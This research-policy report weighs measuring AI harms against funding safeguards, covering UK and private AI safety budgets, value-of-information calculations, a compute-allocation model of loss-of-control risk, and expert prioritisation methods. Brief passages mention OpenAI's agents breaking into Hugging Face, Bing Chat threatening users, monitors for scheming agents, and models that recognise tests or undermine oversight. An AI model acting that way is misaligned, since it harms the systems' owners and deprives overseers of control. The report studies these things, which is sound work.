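On this classification, 54% of the money is for mitigation, 29% is for an institute that does both, and 17% is unclear. Much of the money will pay for running defences rather than research, so these shares aren't directly comparable with those for grants.

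Biosecurity funding can pay for data collection that doesn't measure risk in the sense used here. A laboratory that tracks pathogens might detect an attack early, but a count of dangerous pathogens doesn't show whether AI helped anyone make one. To learn that, investigators would have to trace how the people responsible got their knowledge.

The vulnerability centre could contribute to measurement as well as defence if, besides finding and repairing weaknesses, it published how common serious ones are in hospitals or power companies. Researchers could then combine those figures with AISI's tests of what models can do to better estimate the damage from AI cyberattacks.

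AISI's £120 million is about 14 times the full budget of the systemic grants. HM Treasury doesn't say how much of it is for testing and how much for mitigation, or how many years it covers. Judging by AISI's recent work, more money would probably produce more evidence about what AI systems can do. Whether it would also produce more evidence about harm depends on what AISI chooses to study.

Economics has the clearest new funding for measurement. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, two and a half times the amount in the first phase of systemic grants. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) separately lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. The two amounts may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. Researchers could use a budget that lasts several years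 for repeated surveys, which a 12-month grant can't support.

Headlines about the package can make the research budget look larger than it is. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at about £600 million, but EconoTimes found that this includes £60 million for investing in British AI companies and £18 million for a chip-design academy. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the new laboratory's funding at up to £300 million, of which the government is providing £100 million. The rest is support from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as computing, technical help and credits for using their models, which are useful for analysing data but can't pay nurses to collect samples.

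### A comparison of 24 countries

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared how well prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. The countries include the UK, the US, Canada, Singapore, Japan and China. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 points, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute, and recorded yes or no for each. They grouped the points into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S, the highest, to D on every indicator. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

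| Capacity | Share of countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Monitoring risks and issuing warnings | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk assessment | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | Around a quarter |
| Controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

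The low figure for incident reporting matters most for measurement, because many countries without such reporting depend on press reports. The high figure for monitoring is less encouraging than it looks, because it is based partly on official lists of risks, public warnings and assigned responsibilities, all of which a government can have without counting any harm. Deployment control, a form of mitigation, scored even lower than incident reporting, so the table isn't evidence that governments have neglected only measurement.

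The scoring records only whether a country has dedicated funding for safety research, so spending £1 million counts the same as spending £1 billion. A country with no dedicated funding can still reach the second-highest tier for safety research if it has a national research body, an official method for assessing risk and a recent report. The scoring also does not cover how a country divides its money between measurement and mitigation, or how long its grants last.

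The measure of research output has the same problem. A country gets a yes if a domestic institution has published one safety paper, on any topic from user surveys to a new training method. A government report on AI risk counts whether it contains new data or only summarises other people's.

Missing evidence can also lower a country's tier. Qiao and colleagues recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched, and they warn that it may still exist. They also chose countries partly because public information was available, so the average country is probably less prepared than the average in their sample. Only three of the 24 are lower-middle-income or low-income countries. They were right not to calculate an overall score for any country, because the tiers can't be meaningfully added up.

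The report gives examples of public work on measurement outside the UK. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and Singapore has set up a scheme for evaluating generative AI. Several countries' institutes also test models together through an international network. These examples show that governments are developing shared tests, but not how much they spend on them.

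### The scale of private funding

One private grant can be as large as a whole public programme. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the American foundation Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. That is £27 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, the same as the Alignment Project's total for 60 projects.

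Other private grants are closer in size to AISI's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it had given 11 recipients more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average. One recipient is developing monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, and another a way to detect biological threats. Both projects are mitigation, though the fund also invited proposals for evaluating agents.

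Private funding could soon grow much faster than public funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with plans to list their shares. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, or about 11 times the Alignment Project's total. Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

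## Should money move from mitigation towards measurement?

Some money should move, but only to studies whose results could change a decision. For example, a regulator might use a large study of companion chatbots to decide whether to restrict them. A study of AI cyberattacks on hospitals probably wouldn't change whether hospitals should install security updates, because they already need them to keep out ordinary hackers. Supporters of measurement fear that programmes will pay for safeguards against the wrong harms, while supporters of mitigation fear that the evidence will arrive after the damage. The weight each fear deserves depends on the size of the harm, the price of the safeguard and the time a study takes.

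### The case for measuring first

A safeguard can work perfectly and still prevent almost no harm. If nearly every voter already checks a chatbot's voting deadlines against another source, the money for a filter that removes false deadlines would be better spent on preventing a harm that people don't catch for themselves.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that safety research concentrates on what models can do and neglects what follows from those capabilities in practice. They say that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. They want more funding for such questions, and they want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how it affects the evidence available about AI risks. For example, open models make these risks easier to study, while closed models may make it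 easier to monitor how people use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did, which would leave time to learn from early harms. That assumption seems reasonable for schools or hospitals, which adopt new tools slowly, but it is riskier for cyberattacks, because a hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out.

### Claims that spread without data

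*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed 179 documents and sorted their arguments into 378 issues under 19 topics, of which fairness was the most discussed. Much of this literature repeated earlier publications without adding data, so a claim could seem well established just because many papers cited it. Hagendorff traced the citations for one such claim, that chatbots can help people create pathogens, and found only a handful of experiments, which couldn't show that chatbots helped more than a search engine.

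Hagendorff raised similar objections to claims about privacy leaks, carbon emissions, cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses. Some of these objections are open to question. For example, Hagendorff cites evidence that AI systems emit less carbon than people doing the same tasks, but AI reduces emissions only if it replaces the human work. If people use AI for tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, emissions rise.

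Researchers have since tested several of the claims. For biology, Hong and colleagues made the missing comparison with internet search in their laboratory trial and found no clear difference in completion, even though the models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, however, 80% of the group with models succeeded at one task, compared with 63% of the internet group. This was one of several comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The much larger gains on computer-based problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came from a small sample of ten people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one.

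Doubts about the biology claim were therefore reasonable in 2024, and the newer evidence only partly removes them. The claim about cyberattacks now has much stronger support, because models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A funder who stopped paying for cyber defence in 2024 because there was little data would have made a serious mistake. Hagendorff's review gives funders a good reason to test popular claims, but a lack of data doesn't make a claim false.

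### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments will neglect some risks if they wait for strong evidence, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Testing whether a model makes openly racist statements is easier than detecting subtle differences in how it describes people from different groups.

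A disaster may also come without warning in the data. The US space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Those flights were weak evidence of safety, as is a short series of test runs without a violation, because even a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster per flight would complete nine in a row about one time in 20.

Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They see a similar danger in a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 had commercial ties that were not disclosed in the article, though a general note about unlisted affiliations was later added. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument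 carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues don't oppose measurement, however. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, monitor their use and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the limits, but it makes rules about how developers work more urgent because those rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. By their count, the UK had only one of them in February 2025, a government AI institute.

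Their argument is about regulation, but it also matters for research budgets. If the law required companies to count and report incidents, the companies would pay for much of the data collection. Public programmes could then spend more on measuring what companies can't observe, such as whether users followed bad advice.

Waiting also does direct harm. When the United Nations released its scientific panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising." Waiting is most harmful when the damage can't be reversed. A regulator can withdraw a faulty tutoring product after a bad year, but can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

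More evidence would not have prevented every recent harm. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies act. For example, developers can already filter sexual abuse material out of training data, and they have tools for labelling and detecting fake images. The main obstacle to labelling and detection is getting companies to adopt common standards. Because the remedies already exist in such cases, governments would do better to spend money on adoption and enforcement than on research into mitigation or measurement.

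Some safeguards are also worth having regardless of how much AI adds to a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting access to dangerous biological materials and equipment protects against terrorists whether or not they use a chatbot. They use the term "no regret" policies for measures that help under very different assumptions about AI, and they count more research on AI risks as one.

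### When a study is worth its price

Suppose officials are considering a safeguard that costs £30 million and would prevent 80% of a harm. Without it, the harm has a 30% chance of costing £100 million over the next ten years and a 70% chance of costing £10 million.

Doing nothing costs £37 million on average (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10). The safeguard reduces that loss to a fifth, or £7.4 million, and its £30 million price brings the total to £37.4 million. The two options cost almost the same on average, but either could turn out to be a costly mistake.

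Now suppose a study could tell the officials exactly how large the harm will be. If it is large, they will buy the safeguard for £30 million and still suffer £20 million of harm, a total of £50 million. If it is small, they will do nothing and lose £10 million. Their average cost is £22 million (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10), which is £15 million less than the best they could do without the study. That £15 million is the value of the information and the most they should pay for the study.

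The answer changes if the probability of the large harm is 0.9. Buying the safeguard is then clearly better than doing nothing, and perfect information would help only in the one case in ten where the harm is small.

| Average cost or value, in £ million | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing nothing | 37 | 91 |
| Cost of buying the safeguard now | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Cost of deciding with perfect information | 22 | 46 |
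| Value of perfect information | 15 | 2.2 |
| Value of a study that is right 80% of the time | 8.9 | 0 |

The last row allows for the possibility that a study is wrong. When the probability of a large harm is 0.9, a study that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the officials would buy the safeguard whatever the study found. Even if it found that the harm was small, the probability of a large harm would still be about 0.69, and the safeguard pays for itself at any probability above about 0.31. Information is also worth little when the harm is almost certainly small. At a probability of 0.02, even perfect information is worth only £1 million.

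These figures leave out the price of the study and any harm that occurs while officials wait for the results. Suppose the study costs £5 million and takes one year, the harm is spread evenly over the ten years, and the price of the safeguard doesn't change. If the harm is large, a year without the safeguard adds £8 million of damage. If the probability of large harm is 0.3, waiting adds £2.4 million of damage on average, so a perfect study still saves £7.6 million (15 − 5 − 2.4). A study that is right 80% of the time saves only about £2 million. If the probability is 0.9, waiting adds £7.2 million on average, so even a free and perfect study would leave the officials £5 million worse off than buying the safeguard immediately.

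Officials should study first when the choice is close and the result could change it, and act first when no plausible result would change their minds or when the harm from waiting would outweigh the value of the information. The information also has to reach someone who can use it. If only a company can install the safeguard and it would ignore the study, the result is useless unless a regulator can make the company act.

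Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probabilities. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models, and that forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs an exact figure, but the officials in this example only have to judge whether the probability is clearly above or below 0.31.

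Disagreement between advisers can make a study more valuable. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of the large harm at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.9. Each thinks the right choice is obvious, and by their own estimates perfect information is worth only £2.5 million and £2.2 million respectively. An official who trusts both equally would use the average, 0.475, at which the information is worth about £11.6 million. The advisers might also agree in advance to buy the safeguard if the study finds a large harm, which would prevent a second long argument after the results.

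The calculation is less helpful for catastrophes. If a harm would cost £10 billion and has an estimated probability of 1%, the same £30 million safeguard prevents an average loss of £80 million. If a study halved that estimate, the safeguard would still be worth £40 million, so the officials should buy it either way. But the true probability could be a hundred times lower, which would make the safeguard a poor use of money, and few studies could establish whether it is before the officials have to choose.

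### Developing and testing safeguards while measuring harm

Mitigation research doesn't commit anyone to using the safeguard it produces, so it can start before the harm has been measured. Suppose the safeguard in the example first needs two years of design work costing £5 million, and measuring the harm also takes two years. If researchers do both at once, the safeguard is ready two years sooner than if they measure first. This prevents £16 million of damage if the harm is large, which has a 30% chance, so the average benefit is £4.8 million. The design work is wasted if the harm is small, which has a 70% chance, so the average loss is £3.5 million. Doing both at once is slightly better here, but it would be worse if the design work cost £10 million.

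Testing a safeguard in use can measure the harm and reduce it at the same time. Suppose a company randomly gives a new safeguard to one million of its two million users. During the trial, 1,000 people without the safeguard are harmed, compared with 400 who have it. The trial shows that the harm affects about one in 1,000 unprotected users and that the safeguard prevents about 60% of it. The trial also protects half the users during the research.

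Such a trial can be worthwhile even if everyone agrees that the harm is large. Suppose the harm will certainly cost £100 million, and a £30 million safeguard is equally likely to remove 80% of it or only 10%. Buying the safeguard would bring the average total cost down to £85 million. If a trial first showed whether the safeguard worked, officials could buy it only if it did, and the average would fall to £75 million. The saving would be smaller if most of the £30 million went on building the safeguard, because researchers need a working version to run the trial.

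Trials like this work best for fairly common harms that fall on users. Very rare harms would need far larger trials. If someone uses an AI tool to make a sexual image of a classmate, the victim isn't in the trial, so researchers would have to find victims some other way. A company also should not withhold a safeguard it already knows is effective, but if it can't reach everyone at once, it can compare users who receive the safeguard early with those who receive it later.

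Public programmes could pay for more of these trials and still fund mitigation. If AISI had reserved 10% of the Alignment Project's £27 million for testing safeguards in use, it would have had £2.7 million for those tests, about two-thirds of the budget for its 20 seed grants. Much of the project's research concerns future systems and may not yet be ready to test on users. But a funder could ask every applicant with a usable safeguard how they would test whether it prevents harm.

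### An economic model of safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a different decision, how to divide an AI company's computing power among making its models more capable, researching safety, and serving customers. In the model, a regulator chooses the division that gives the lowest chance of humans losing control of AI. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay any advance in AI by more than 12 months.

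The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. Its main version makes these assumptions:

- At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.
- The company starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers.
- A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%.
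- The danger ends when the period does.

Gan took the 75% and 40% figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as judgements about a scenario. Using the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause was Gan's own choice.

In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period. That is enough to raise the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to about 15% throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that safety computing power early lowers it to 51%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power on safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the advance in capability. Early safety research is more useful because its findings protect against everything that follows. It also takes less service away from customers, because the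 company has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends largely on how much of the computing power used for capability research could serve customers once that research is finished, and also on how much the company spends on research now. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing expenditure in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. From these figures, Gan concludes that the computing power for the extra safety work should come from capability research, which would slow that research.

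A public funder can't use the model to decide how to divide grants between measurement and mitigation. It treats safety research as a single activity that reduces danger, and Gan set the effectiveness of that research to match the assumed benefit of a pause. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from the assumption that safety research works, and isn't evidence for it. The model is also about computing power inside one company, and interviewing teenagers about chatbots, for example, takes very little computing power.

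The most useful part for a funder is Gan's test of how much a regulator would gain from knowing more. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research works, including some in which it is less productive or also makes models more capable. In the ten versions where it doesn't make models more capable, a single fixed division of computing power came within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed division the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. Learning more about how productive safety research is would therefore hardly change the regulator's choice, even though it could greatly change the forecast. In one version, where the danger continues after the period ends, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% under the chosen division.

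Learning whether safety research also makes models more capable was much more valuable. In the main comparison, not knowing this could raise the chance of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points, and finding out would remove that added risk. Gan's test assumed that the answers were free and always correct, so it doesn't show that the productivity of safety research is never worth measuring.

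Funders could start by collecting better basic data. Anthropic has estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing, but Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels from a single week. Public programmes could also require the teams they fund to test whether a new safety technique makes a model more capable. This would add little to the cost of many technical projects, because researchers could run standard capability tests before and after applying the technique.

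## How can a public programme choose among the missing questions?

A programme that sets money aside for measurement still can't pay for every missing study. Its staff may have to choose among following companion chatbot users for several years, testing whether a safeguard works in real use, and studying whether competition makes companies cut their testing short. They can ask experts, hold a meeting to agree on a list, map existing studies, or score the candidate studies against fixed criteria. It makes sense to combine these methods, because experts may agree that a risk is serious without knowing whether anyone could study it, and a map of existing studies can identify gaps without showing which ones matter.

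### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgements. The organisers define each risk, recruit people who know about it, ask them all for the same estimates, and combine the answers. In a Delphi study, participants also see the group's anonymous results and reasons, and can revise their answers in further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous participant to sway the rest.

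*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

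For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

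| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

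Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The five were the three shown in the table at 11% or 12%, environmental harm, and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing the risks. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

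Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, and they warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who choose to work on a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Only 68 of the 272 experts rated competitive dynamics, and they had little data. Their 16.6% figure is a reason to study competition, but it can't replace the missing measurement.

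The percentages also can't be combined as if the 18 risks were independent, because the risks overlap. Doing so would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but the experts never estimated that combined chance. The severity averages lose even more information, because very different forecasts can have the same average. An expert who expects serious but limited harm, and splits the points equally between levels 3 and 4, produces an average of 3.5. So does one who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, and puts 37.5 points on "negligible" and 62.5 on "catastrophic".

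A high severity score also doesn't show that research would help. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce or to study. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points with pragmatic mitigations, one of the largest drops. This could mean that experts think competition is fairly easy to manage, that they expect some protections already under way to work, or that a high estimate has more room to fall. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

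O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did ask about feasibility. They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 experts rated the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

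Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better tests of dangerous capabilities. But the survey left out policy and research on AI's social setting, so the experts could not vote for studies of companion users or of competition between companies. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability at that budget. They included protecting the hardware and software supply chain and understanding how models reason internally. For these eight areas, O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years.

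The ranking order is fragile because so few people rated each area. The top area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third. The organisers also recruited mainly among people who had written prominent papers in each area, who have an obvious reason to think their own subject is important and that $10 million would help.

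### Agreeing on a list in a meeting

At a consensus meeting, people discuss a list directly and revise it until most of them can accept it. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore for two days to do this for technical AI safety research. They came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers prepared a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities. A steering committee of 14 and the other participants commented on it in several rounds, in writing and in person, and the writers kept the points that had broad support.

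The final list has four parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures. The fourth became a separate part in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Three subjects received special emphasis:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks, biological threats and sexual images made without consent
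- making open-weight models safer
- testing and controlling models that recognise tests or undermine human oversight

Much of the list is measurement, such as studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers and counts of how often AI-generated sexual abuse images harm children. The list also recommends trials of chatbots' effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. The participants thought that current research greatly neglects AI's effects on society.

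The list's main weakness as a guide to spending is that it doesn't rank its items or estimate their cost. Participants agreed that the subjects were important but not on how to prioritise them. Meetings can often reach agreement by adding items, which doesn't help a funder that has to reject most of what it considers. The meeting also left out research on AI policy, which would probably include studies of competition between developers. The list's agreement with other expert reviews isn't independent confirmation, because the draft drew on one of them and that review's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was on the steering committee.

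Health researchers have a method that forces a choice among unanswered questions. In 2004, the British physician Iain Chalmers started the James Lind Alliance, a non-profit that brings patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships". According to *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders*, the Alliance was a response to a marked mismatch between the treatments researchers were studying and those patients and clinicians wanted them to study.

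*What Matters Most*, which reports a partnership on childhood cancer in Australia, describes the standard steps. The organisers set up a steering group and survey people about what they want to know. They combine similar answers into research questions and search the literature to check that the questions are still unanswered. A second survey shortens the list, a workshop agrees on ten priorities, and the organisers publish them. *Ideometrics*, a paper on ways of generating and ranking research ideas, says that these lists inform research funding, medical guidelines and policy planning.

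A partnership on companion chatbots could follow the same steps with teenagers, parents, doctors and teachers. The literature check would be especially useful because many participants won't know what researchers have already found. Companies could explain what data they hold, but they probably should not vote on which of their products researchers investigate. The method would work less well for a risk such as biological misuse, where few people have relevant experience and an open survey might collect dangerous ideas.

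### How the choice of panel changes the priorities

Different groups worry about different risks, so a funder's choice of whom to ask partly determines the result. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared 18 reports by AI committees in US states with the research documents behind an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository. They counted how many documents in each set mentioned each risk.

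| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 5% |

The paper's text gives 13% instead of 16% for cyberattacks and weapons in state reports, but both are far below 57%. The gap on competition is weaker evidence, because 5% of 18 reports is one report and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, the risk that tied for the highest severity in the Delphi study hardly appears in the state reports.

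The committees' membership and goals may explain some of the contrast. Eleven of the 18 wanted to promote economic growth, and the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups. States also run services such as schools and benefit offices, where unequal performance is an immediate problem. A committee may feel it can do little about an international race between developers. The comparison also exaggerates the differences somewhat, because the research documents, unlike the state reports, were all written to classify risks.

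Members of the public notice still other risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 US adults in August 2025. Li and Bickersteth had also worked on the earlier review of 499 incidents. Each participant read about someone using a fictional chatbot, for example to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half of the scenarios described a failure, and in the other half participants had to suggest what might go wrong.

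About 27% of the failures participants suggested were invented facts, and about 28% were poor or unsatisfactory answers. Few people mentioned malicious use or how companies collect training data, although both contributed to many of the 499 incidents. When explaining their view of AI's overall impact, 13% of participants mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Nearly half thought governments should deal with the harms, and nearly half thought AI companies should.

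Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. About 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a national survey. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as attackers. But the scenarios led participants to name a wider range of risks than general questions did, including injury and financial loss. A funder that consults the public should therefore describe specific situations instead of asking which AI risks worry people most.

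The same group of experts can rank risks differently depending on the question. Saeri and colleagues also asked all of their experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but 20th by severity. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk scored its severity, while everyone could vote on their top concerns. The severity scale may also suit sudden disasters better than a gradual loss of skill.

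A funder should therefore ask several groups separately and compare their lists before merging them. If experts rank competition near the top and the public doesn't mention it, averaging the lists would put it in the middle, where neither group would. Specialists probably deserve more weight on risks that few people could observe, and users on harms they encounter every day. The state reports and the public survey didn't cover what researchers should study, so they show which subjects a panel might overlook, but not how its members would spend a budget.

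Even a list from a narrow panel can be useful. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* describes a 2015 list that health professionals drew up without patients or families. Researchers have since addressed most of the priorities in studies at several hospitals, and the results helped update national guidelines. The same research network chose the questions and ran much of the research, so the studies might have happened without the list. But agreeing on the questions probably made it easier for hospitals to work together.

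### Mapping the evidence

An evidence gap map is a table that shows where studies exist. Researchers choose the rows and columns, search the literature systematically, judge the quality of each study, and place it in the right cell. In health, the rows are often treatments and the columns outcomes, such as survival or pain. Funders of health and international development research use these maps before they commission new work. They may fund a new study if a cell is empty, or only a review that combines the existing results if it already holds many studies.

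For AI, the columns could be the steps between a failure and a harm. Two rows, filled in with studies described earlier, might look like this:

| Subject | How often AI fails or can do harm | How many people meet it | Whether people are harmed | Whether safeguards help in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Tests of models trained to sound warmer | Surveys and company figures | A 21-day trial and a survey repeated after about a year | Empty |
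| AI cyberattacks | Several tests on simulated networks | Empty | Empty | Empty |

A real map would need a full literature search, which might fill some of the empty cells. It would also record the quality of the studies, because otherwise a cell with one small trial could look as well covered as a cell with ten large ones.

The choice of rows and columns can hide a gap. Competition between developers doesn't fit this table, because it harms people only indirectly. Without an added row for it, the table would not show that the evidence was missing. An empty cell also doesn't show that a study is worth doing. Researchers may have left it empty because the answer would change nothing, or because nobody can get the data.

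A map also goes out of date as researchers publish new work. The team that made it could repeat the search every few months and use a language model to screen new papers, with people checking a sample of the model's decisions. That would cost far less than starting again, and other funders could use the same map.

### Scoring the candidates

Scoring makes the reasons for a choice visible. The funder chooses its criteria and defines what the highest and lowest scores mean before it sees any proposals. Several people then score each proposal separately, discuss large differences, and check whether the ranking changes if they alter the criteria or their weights.

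Three criteria cover most of what matters for measurement. Decision value, an informal version of the value-of-information calculation, is how much the answer could improve a real decision. Reducible uncertainty is how much a study could reduce what people don't know. Feasibility is whether researchers could get the data, participants and time they need. The scores below are illustrative and range from 1 to 5.

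| Candidate | Decision value | Reducible uncertainty | Feasibility | Total | Total without feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial of safeguards | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Long study of companion users | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Measure of competitive pressure | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The field trial ranks first and the measure of competition last. If feasibility is left out of the scores, the top two studies tie and the measure of competition is only one point behind, so the ranking depends heavily on how easy each study would be. A funder that counts feasibility will tend to choose studies researchers already know how to do, but ignoring it may mean spending years on a study that never gets its data.

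The rule for combining scores also matters. If the funder multiplies them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their two criteria, the field trial scores 60, the companion study 48 and competition 20. The order stays the same, but competition falls from three-quarters of the top score to one-third. If reducible uncertainty counts double, the field trial and the companion study tie at 15, and competition scores 11. Small disagreements between assessors can reverse the order. If one assessor rates the field trial's feasibility at 3 and the companion study's at 4, the companion study ranks first, by 12 to 11.

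Such totals look more precise than they are. Adding scores also lets a strength on one criterion hide a fatal weakness on another. A study that couldn't change any decision might score 1, 5 and 5, for the same total of 11 as the companion study. Funders can prevent this by requiring a minimum score for decision value. They should also treat totals that differ by a point or two as equal and decide between those proposals by discussion.

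A programme can use a low feasibility score to identify work to fund. Researchers struggle to measure competitive pressure mainly because companies keep their testing schedules private. A small grant could pay a team to negotiate access to those schedules and check whether they are detailed enough to use. If the team succeeded, the scores for reducible uncertainty and feasibility might both rise to 4. That would bring the total to 13 and move the study of competitive pressure from last place to first.

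### From a ranking to a portfolio

Studies differ in cost, so a funder can't simply work down the ranking until the money runs out. Suppose the field trial costs £2 million, the companion study £4 million and the measure of competition £1 million. With £6 million, the funder can afford the first two. With £5 million, it can afford the trial and the measure of competition. It could put the remaining £2 million towards a first stage of the companion study, provided the results would be useful even if nobody paid for the rest.

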